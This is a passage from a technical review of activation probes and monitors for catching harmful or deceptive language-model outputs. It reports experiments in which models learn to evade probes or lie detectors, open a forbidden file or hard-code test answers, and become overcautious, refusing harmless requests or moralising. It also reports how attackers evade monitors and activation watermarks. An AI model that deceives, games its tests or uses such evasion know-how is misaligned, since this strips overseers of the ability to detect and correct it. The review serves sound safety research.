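The first thing to measure is the false positive rate, because whether an alarm goes off depends on the threshold. The harmless test set should include refusals and questions that sound dangerous, since false alarms rose on such questions in Tsatsos's tests. The set also has to be large. If 3,000 harmless responses raise no alarm, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 responses with no alarm.

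With the threshold reset, the provider can measure the evasion rate on harmful responses. These should come from the updated model. Replaying old answers through it is easier, but the new model may write differently, especially after training on long reasoning. The results then point to a repair:

| Original monitor, old threshold | Original monitor, new threshold | Refitted probe | Likely problem | Repair |
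|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Good | Scores have shifted | Keep the new threshold |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The direction has moved | Refit the probe |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The signal has gone or become harder to read | Repeat the training |

For a secret watermark, the second row is ambiguous. The refitted probe may have found the model's natural harm direction after the watermark disappeared, and relying on that direction would lose the protection of the secret key. To find out, the provider would have to fine-tune an unwatermarked copy the same way and check whether a probe on it works equally well.

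A text monitor needs less of this work because updating the model doesn't change the monitor, though its error rates may still shift if the model's style does. The difference is greatest for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Each customer's version is a separate update, and testing the probe on thousands of them could use up much of the computation that the probe saves.

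## Does training against a monitor blind it?

Ordinary fine-tuning damages a monitor only as a side effect. But a developer can also train a model against a monitor, by penalising the model whenever its responses score high. This becomes more tempting as monitors improve, so a reliable signature of deception or harmful content would be an obvious signal to train on. The danger is that the model keeps deceiving or producing harmful content while its score falls. Researchers have studied this mainly with ordinary probes, and they disagree about how serious it is.

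### The argument over a ban

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argued that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the methods they use to inspect how it reached that output. Developers rely on those methods to detect misbehavior, and a model trained on them may learn to defeat them. The argument applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

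Many critics compare a probe to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to check what a model has learned. A probe can serve as an independent check if the developer trains only on text. But if the developer trains on the probe and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may be impossible to tell whether the behaviour is gone or just harder to see.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) replied that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than others. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for other concepts intact. Nanda also doubts that the test set is worth much yet, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough. In the comments, one critic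 answered that companies adopt useful techniques unless someone has already shown the techniques to be harmful, so an open question won't stop them.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of the evidence, proposes a narrower rule. Developers may train on an internal measure if they keep other measures out of training and those measures don't fail in the same way. The second condition is hard to check, because two monitors may share blind spots that no test has revealed.

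Nanda made two testable predictions. The first is that training will break a probe less often when good behaviour is an easy alternative. The second is that refitting the probe repeatedly during training will do more lasting damage than using a fixed one, because it rewards the model for becoming hard to probe in general.

### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully 60% of the time, with a probe score of 3, and harmlessly 40% of the time, with a score of −1. The average score is 1.4. Training can lower it by making harmful answers less frequent or by changing the activations that accompany them.

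| What training changes | Share of harmful answers | Score of a harmful answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 3 | 1.4 |
| The responses | 10% | 3 | −0.6 |
| The activations | 60% | −1 | −1 |

The last row has the lowest score, although the model is exactly as harmful as before.

Fel and colleagues, the Goodfire team whose five levels of monitoring appear in the first section, show that the mathematics separates these two paths. The gradient, which tells the training software how to adjust each weight, is a sum of two terms:

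gradient = average of (score × gradient of the response's log-probability) + average of (gradient of the score for that same response)

Reinforcement learning normally uses only the first term. The software subtracts the probe's score from the reward as if it were a fixed number, then makes high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call such a score *detached*. If the software also calculates how the weights affect the score itself, the gradient passes through the probe into the activations, and training uses both terms.

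Detaching the score removes the direct pressure on the activations, but they can still drift because the same weights determine both the model's responses and its activations. A developer can stop this drift from affecting the reward by having a frozen copy of the original model read each response and scoring the copy's activations. The review reports that Prasad and colleagues did this when training a model to hallucinate less, and that their probes still worked on the trained model. Even then, a model may learn to write forbidden content in a form that scores low.

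### Frozen and updated probes

In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, reported a method that deliberately opens both paths. They used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The loss is

loss = probe loss + β × KL penalty

where the probe loss is the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + score). A positive score means harmful. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The KL penalty applies only to ordinary requests, and β sets its weight.

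Training took 50 steps. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored the activations at layer 19. The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. A *frozen* probe stayed fixed throughout. In their main method, they *updated* the probe after each step by continuing to fit it to the same 1,500 labelled answers, using the current model's activations. In the third version, they fitted a new probe from scratch after each step.

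The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 dangerous requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is the AUROC of a refitted linear probe on held-out answers.

| Model and probes used in training | Before training | Frozen | Updated | New at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 (0.88) | 0.61 (0.88) | 0.06 (0.87) | 0.09 (0.88) |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 (0.88) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.01 (0.85) | 0.05 (0.84) |
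| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 (0.89) | 0.53 (0.90) | 0.22 (0.90) | 0.10 (0.90) |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 (0.89) | 0.63 (0.87) | 0.05 (0.87) | 0.22 (0.86) |

Frozen probes failed as critics had predicted. The probe loss fell to zero while the models remained largely harmful, because the activations for both harmful and harmless answers had moved to the side that the probe scored as harmless. Updating the probe let it track the activations as they moved, and the models' behaviour then changed.

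The refitted probes worked about equally well in every column, including on the models that had evaded a frozen probe and were still harmful. A developer who refitted the probe could therefore have detected the failure. The results also give little support to Nanda's second prediction, since frequent updates did hardly more damage than a frozen probe. The only hint of it is that some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers fitted a new probe at each step. However, training lasted only 50 steps, and a longer run might give different results.

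The trained models were safer but often useless. A probe loss penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but left out the dangerous information. Many responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, much like the output of a model whose circuit breaker has fired.

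Libon and colleagues also trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one updated linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent: when the original model wrote an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, a trained model objected that the fossils show otherwise. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best stage of training.

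After training, refitted honesty probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of instructed lies used to fit them, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK, where the model's honesty improved, they reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before. Training therefore preserved what the probes could detect, but they were already weak monitors on MASK.

### The forbidden file

Fel and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether a probe could stop a model from cheating when cheating earned the highest reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They gave the model only a range containing the target. The exact target was in a second file, and they instructed the model in the prompt not to open it.

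A correct solution earned 1 point on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth. The model could earn the full reward every time either by reading the forbidden file or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

The researchers fitted probes to activations recorded when the model called a software tool, with each call labelled as allowed or not. They also tried a direction computed as the difference between average activations on unrelated programming examples. During training, the model made 32 attempts at each puzzle, and each attempt was scored by its highest-scoring token. An attempt that scored one standard deviation above the average for its group of 32 was penalized by up to 0.4 points.

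Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Every version of the probe penalty nearly eliminated the cheating and raised honest solutions to between 96% and 98%. Discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

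The change carried over to chess puzzles that the models had never trained on, where a forbidden file held the best move. The original model opened that file in 30% of games. The rate was 99% after ordinary Countdown training and at most 0.4% after training with a probe penalty.

When gradients passed through the original probe, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. With a detached score, its accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every version.

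Even in the better result, a monitor already in service got substantially worse, with its average error rate rising from 2% to between 10% and 13%. The researchers also tested the probes on attempts written by the original model and replayed through the trained one, so the figures don't measure how well a probe would catch any cheating the trained model came up with itself. The task also gave the model an easy honest way to earn full reward, and Nanda expected training to leave probes intact under that condition.

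### Harmful answers with and without the gradient

For harmful content, Fel and colleagues reran Libon and colleagues' probe loss as a comparison, using the same models and much of the same data. Fel and colleagues' method uses a detached score as the entire reward. The score measures how far activations lie along the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. In the version below, the activations come from a frozen copy of the original model.

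| Measure | Mistral, before | Mistral, probe loss | Mistral, detached reward | Llama, before | Llama, probe loss | Llama, detached reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness on JailbreakBench | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Harmfulness on ClearHarm | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| New safe prompts answered | 91% | 91% | 67% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| AUROC of original probe | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

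The detached reward made the models less harmful and preserved the original probe, but it also made them refuse more. Models trained with it refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts used to choose when to stop training, while models trained with the probe loss refused 2% to 10%. The third row is a fairer measure because its prompts were not used to make that choice, and there Mistral did not answer a third of the safe requests.

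The comparison may understate what the probe loss can do. In the rerun, Mistral's harmfulness on ClearHarm fell only to 0.21, while Libon and colleagues reached 0.06 with one updated linear probe and 0.01 with 16 nonlinear ones. The Goodfire results also come from one run per setting.

When gradients passed through a probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. This happened whether the probe used in training was fixed or refitted after each update. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers used the same probe as a detached reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86 without refitting.

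To isolate the effect of the gradient, the researchers in another experiment took a training method that scored only a frozen copy's activations and added the probe loss on the trained model's own activations. This cut the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The drop is good evidence that applying the probe loss directly to the model's activations causes most of the damage.

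Converting these AUROCs with the equal bell curves from the first section shows how much detection is at stake.

| State of the probe | AUROC | Harmful cases caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.87 | 23% |
| Original probe, after training with a detached score | 0.84–0.86 | 18–21% |
| Original probe, after training through the probe | 0.58–0.64 | 2–3% |
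| Refitted probe, after training through the probe | 0.84–0.86 | 18–21% |

Training through the probe destroyed nearly all of the original probe's ability to detect forbidden states. But these probes were weak detectors before training, so the experiment can't show whether a very accurate monitor would lose as large a share of its ability.

In a longer run of 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04. The original probes at other layers also lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward, so switching to one of them would not have solved the problem.

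Longer training with the detached reward caused a different problem. The models' answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were unhelpful. The frozen copy kept the reward from depending on the changing activations, but the reward did not require answers to be useful.

### When is a model still monitorable?

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes need not undermine monitoring, because a new linear probe works nearly as well after training as before. Fel and colleagues found the same when they refitted their probes, but they also tested the original probe, and it had failed. The two groups disagree about whether a model counts as monitorable when its old monitor no longer works.

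The answer depends on who does the monitoring. A developer who has just trained against a probe knows to refit it. But if a company installed a probe on last month's model and then received an update without being told how it was trained, the company wouldn't know that its probe needs refitting, so the original probe's failure is the result that matters to it.

Refitting is also least reliable for misconduct that nobody has labelled, which is what most worries the critics and what a test set is supposed to reveal. A refitted probe shows only that the model still represents a concept in the kinds of example used to fit the probe.

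The original direction matters even more for a secret signature such as an activation watermark. If training passed gradients through the watermark's score, it could push harmful activations away from the secret key, and refitting a probe would not restore the key's protection. Scoring a frozen copy of the watermarked model would avoid that direct pressure, but no experiment here tested this on a watermark.

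### Training on text can damage probes too

Probes may stop working after training even if the training didn't use them. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared training that used probes with training that used an ordinary text classifier. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. Either the classifier or the probes then picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The probes were used only to select replies, so no gradient passed through them.

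Toxic replies fell from 23% to the levels in the table. The "unused" probes are original probes that were not used to choose the replies.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of unused original probes | AUROC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Surprisingly, training with the text classifier damaged the probes more than training with the probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probes' preferences favors keeping the features that the probes read. The result needs repeating, because they ran each version only once and describe the measurements as noisy.

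They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a penalty whose gradients passed through a fixed probe. The penalty barely helped, as toxic replies rose to 35% with it and 38% without it. The probes used in training reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 afterwards, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning with no penalty. This fits the Goodfire finding that passing gradients through a probe harms the probe, although the effect here was much smaller.

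Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, found a more serious case in reinforcement learning. Their models had to write a Python function and could see the test that would grade it, so they could cheat by hard-coding the expected answer. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 under training with no probe penalty. Adding a penalty did not increase the drift.

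Even new probes fitted after training failed when the researchers fitted them to other kinds of deception, but a new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding detected it perfectly. Meanwhile, the share of the models' responses that called hard-coding acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models may have stopped representing this kind of cheating as dishonest, which would explain why general deception probes missed it.

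These results weaken the case for a rule that bans only training on probes. Training on text or test results can also make a probe fail, and a developer who relies on such a rule might not think to check for this.

### Training with lie detectors

A detached score protects the activations from direct pressure, but the model can still learn to produce text that the monitor misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when this happens. Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with two kinds of human reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a pleasing lie if they don't recognise it, while expensive reviewers always recognise lies. A probe's output determines which responses the expensive reviewers see.

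The researchers simulated these reviewers on 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant can admit or conceal that it recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

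If the probe catches a share p of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

The truth is worth more than a lie once p exceeds one third. A model that can't predict which lies the probe will catch should therefore become honest even with a mediocre probe. But a model that tries many kinds of lie during training may discover which ones the probe misses, and for those lies p is close to zero.

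Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of paired answers, so the model never tries out lies of its own. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write new answers and rewards the better ones. GRPO sometimes produced models that lied more than 85% of the time while evading the detector.

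The models evaded the probe by changing what they wrote. The researchers used the probe only to label examples, and they measured detection with the original model's activations, which training could not change. GRPO produced honest models when the probe caught enough lies or when the KL penalty was strong enough to keep the model close to its honest starting point.

A company would want few false alarms because they waste the time of expensive reviewers, but a threshold strict enough to prevent them also misses more lies. In these experiments, the probe caught only about 35% of lies when the researchers allowed no false positives, and almost all lies at a false positive rate of 25%. Training can reward the lies that the probe misses, so a strict threshold makes the model more likely to learn to evade the probe.

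Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the coding task. Some of their models learned to explain the cheating in ways that made even the original model's activations look honest to the probe. Stronger KL and probe penalties made honest solutions much more likely. The review reports that when both penalties were high enough, honest models passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat, and that this held for all four models in the study.

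Updating the probes during training made little difference to honesty in that study but was decisive for Libon and colleagues. The difference probably comes from whether gradients pass through the probe. When they do, a fixed probe quickly stops matching the activations. When the score is detached, no gradient directly pushes the activations away from the probe, so refitting has less to correct.

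Models deliberately trained to evade probes have succeeded. According to the review, those models were rewarded for producing exactly the content the probes detected, so no honest response could have earned as much. Countdown and the coding task each had an honest solution, and a strong enough penalty could make it the better choice.

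## Do these signatures hold against people who try to avoid them?

Users can't retrain a hosted model, but they can choose their prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the prompt gets a harmful response from the model and keeps the monitor's score below the threshold. Without the first condition, rewording a request until it became harmless would count as evasion.

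### What the attacker knows

A monitor's measured robustness depends on what the attackers knew about it, and in some tests they knew nothing. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replayed existing attacks on Reflection AI's model Beam and estimated that a probe would cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted to Beam but not to the probe, so the result shows only that the probe would catch about 93% of otherwise successful attacks by people who aren't trying to avoid it.

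A better-informed attacker knows the monitor's design but not some secret part of it, such as a key. Seeing which responses raise an alarm would help this attacker. An attacker who knows everything, including the key and the threshold, can calculate any response's score in advance.

The same probe can look strong or weak depending on which attacks it is tested against. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught all attacks of two evasive kinds, but only 65% of attacks chosen because they scored low on that probe. On a Mistral model, a more specialised probe caught none of the evasive attacks.

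### Why a secret key might help

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful responses, and anyone can download both the monitor and the model. An attacker tests 1,000 harmful prompts on a private copy, finds ten that raise no alarm, and sends only those ten to the real service. If the service behaves like the copy, all ten get through despite the monitor's 99% detection rate. The provider never sees the 990 failed attempts, so it can't learn from them.

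Keeping an ordinary probe private isn't enough, because an attacker can train a similar one on the same base model. Keeping the model private may not be enough either. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that within a family of models, attacks transferred more often between models with similar activations (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, the correlation was negative. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a public model from the same family as the private one.

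Activation watermarking uses a secret random direction as its key, so an attacker can copy the method but has to practise with a different key. If evading one key doesn't make evading another more likely, the ten prompts from the example would face the same 99% detection rate as any others. But some responses might produce only a weak watermark under any key, and those would still escape detection.

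### Testing the watermark against informed attackers

Aremu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the base model and the watermarking method and can query the watermarked model without limit. The attacker doesn't know the key and can't see the monitor's decisions.

They adapted AutoDAN, an automated search for wording, to favour prompts that also evaded a stand-in monitor. The stand-in was a smaller Qwen3Guard for the two text monitors, a separately trained probe for the ordinary probe, and a detector with a different key for the watermark. The table gives evasion rates at a 1% false positive rate.

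| Monitor | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% ± 11 | 68% |

Informed attackers evaded the watermark less than half as often as they evaded any other monitor. The figure for Qwen3Guard may overstate how well it resists attack, because the attacker practised on a version with 4 billion parameters while the deployed one had 8 billion. Anyone can download the larger version, and an attacker who tests prompts on an exact copy should nearly always get them through.

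The watermark's 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, and individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. The standard deviation across pairs was 11 percentage points. With 200 harmful prompts per key, chance alone would produce about 3 points, so the differences are probably real. A provider could therefore end up with a key that is easier to evade than average. It could test a new key on prompts written to evade other keys, and repeat the training if too many got through.

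Aremu and colleagues also tried practising on four keys at once, to find responses with a weak watermark under any key. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 were harmful and evaded all four keys, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth. This rate is almost the same as after practising on one key, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%, so the test can't rule out a substantial advantage from practising on more keys.

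The reported overall success rate is 0.6%, or 6 in 1,000 candidates. This measures the attacker's effort better than the provider's risk. The attacker can privately discard the 984 candidates that fail, so the provider would face only the 16 that passed, and more than a third of those would evade its monitor.

### Why did informed attackers do worse?

Informed attackers evaded the watermark 37% of the time, oddly less than the 68% for uninformed ones. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one random key doesn't help evade another. That would explain why practice doesn't help, but not why it would make an attacker worse. If evasion of the two keys were independent, prompts selected for evading one should evade the other as often as unselected prompts. If some responses have a weak watermark under any key, as the researchers believe, the selected prompts should evade the second key more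 often.

The two figures probably cover different kinds of prompts. The researchers kept uninformed prompts if the original model answered them harmfully. They kept informed prompts only if the response was harmful and also evaded the stand-in, and this extra requirement may have led the search to different wording. The two text monitors also missed fewer responses from informed attackers, although neither monitor has a key. This suggests that the informed prompts produced responses that were easier to detect in general.

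Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of prompts matters. They developed attacks on a watermarked Mistral model and sent them unchanged to Qwen. Ordinary Qwen answered 31.7% of the AutoDAN prompts harmfully, while watermarked Qwen gave harmful, undetected responses to 0.5%. If the watermarked model answered harmfully as often as the ordinary one, about 2% of its harmful answers evaded detection. The same calculation gives 55% for requests translated into other languages, higher than the 34% measured with uninformed attackers.

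A fairer comparison would start with one set of harmful prompts and check whether those that evade another key are more likely to evade the deployed one. Until someone does this, a provider should plan on an evasion rate of at least 68% for this kind of attack, and better attacks may push it higher. An informed attacker can always ignore what they know and use the ordinary method, so each monitor should be judged by its higher evasion rate. By that measure, the watermark is still the best of the four monitors, but its lead over the next best shrinks from 42 percentage points to 20.

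A monitor that misses most harmful responses can still catch persistent users. If it misses 68% of harmful responses and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of five harmful responses is 0.68⁵, or 15%. If it misses 37%, the chance is below 1%. However, the misses are not independent when someone finds a prompt that evades the monitor and reuses it.

### When the attacker can see the alarms

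Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the detector, and they make no claims about them. If an alarm blocks the response or closes the account, the provider unintentionally reveals to the user that the score was too high. The watermark results therefore apply to silent monitoring with later review, and a provider that wants to block responses immediately would need new tests. The watermarked weights also have to stay private, because the training builds the secret direction into the model's activations.

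The evidence is better for monitors that don't rely on a trained signature. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a text classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, human testers found no single method that drew answers to all eight dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These testers could presumably learn from refusals.

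The test looked for universal methods, so it doesn't show how often a single harmful answer got through. It also doesn't prove that no universal method exists. The bounty programme had found none for an earlier version without probes either, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In the Gemini study, automated optimisation raised the success rate only from 20% to 26%, and several rounds of adapting an attack worked no better than repeating the first round.

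### Jailbreaks against probe-trained models

Training against probes may also make a model harder to jailbreak. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues tested this with 40 dangerous requests and two standard attacks. One attack optimises text added to the prompt, and the other supplies the opening of a harmful answer. For comparison, they used DPO to train models to prefer a harmless answer over a harmful one. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

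| Model | Plain request | Optimised prompt | Supplied opening | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, DPO with 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, DPO with 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, one updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
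| Llama, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama, DPO with 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama, DPO with 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama, one updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Llama, 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The probe-trained models did better than DPO in every column except optimised prompts on Llama, where DPO with 750 pairs had the lowest score, 0.03. But that DPO model scored 0.52 on plain requests, so an attacker could use those instead. The optimised prompts also made both original models less harmful than plain requests did, which suggests that this attack is a poor test of models that already comply.

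Attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply are more informative. Even ordinary Llama 3, with its refusals intact, scored 0.59 against them, while the version trained with 16 nonlinear probes scored 0.07. Probe training may help because the model learns to continue harmlessly after an agreeable opening, as in the recipe for a "bomb" dish. Broken text also accounts for some of the low scores.

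Libon and colleagues warn that neither attack was adapted to their method, so these results belong with those for uninformed attackers. The results also cover only what the models write. Nobody tested whether an attacker could produce harmful answers that evade a probe refitted to these models.

### Later tests of circuit breakers and activation monitors

Later evaluations of circuit breakers were much less favourable than the first, by Zou and colleagues. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites a study in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both released models. Those attacks altered the model's input vectors directly, which users of a hosted service normally can't do.

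Results for attacks made of ordinary text vary widely. Wertheizer and colleagues found success rates of 0% to 2% on the two models. In *D-Judge* (2026), circuit breakers reduced the average success of five multi-message attacks on Llama 3 from 45.6% to 17.0%. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that only 65% of Llama 3's responses to 100 attack prompts were safe. But it describes circuit breakers as moving activations towards a fixed refusal direction, which is not how rerouting works, so its comparison may be unreliable.

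Wertheizer and colleagues also found that circuit breakers garbled 77% of Llama 3's answers and 22% of Mistral's on OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are harmless. Llama's measured refusal rate fell by 49 percentage points because garbled answers don't count as refusals. The garbling is further evidence that an alarm based on the circuit breaker would often go off on harmless requests.

Derya and Sunar review earlier work in which attackers also defeated activation monitors by optimising against them, including monitors that use thousands of dimensions. They themselves attacked JBShield, a monitor whose developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings. An attack adapted to JBShield succeeded up to 53% of the time.

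Derya and Sunar then built a detector that compares activations across several layers and token positions. Their best attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation, even though they had full knowledge of the detector. But as with the watermark, resistance to an informed attack did not guarantee resistance to an ordinary one. The detector missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an existing method that rewrites requests in natural language and was not adapted to the detector.
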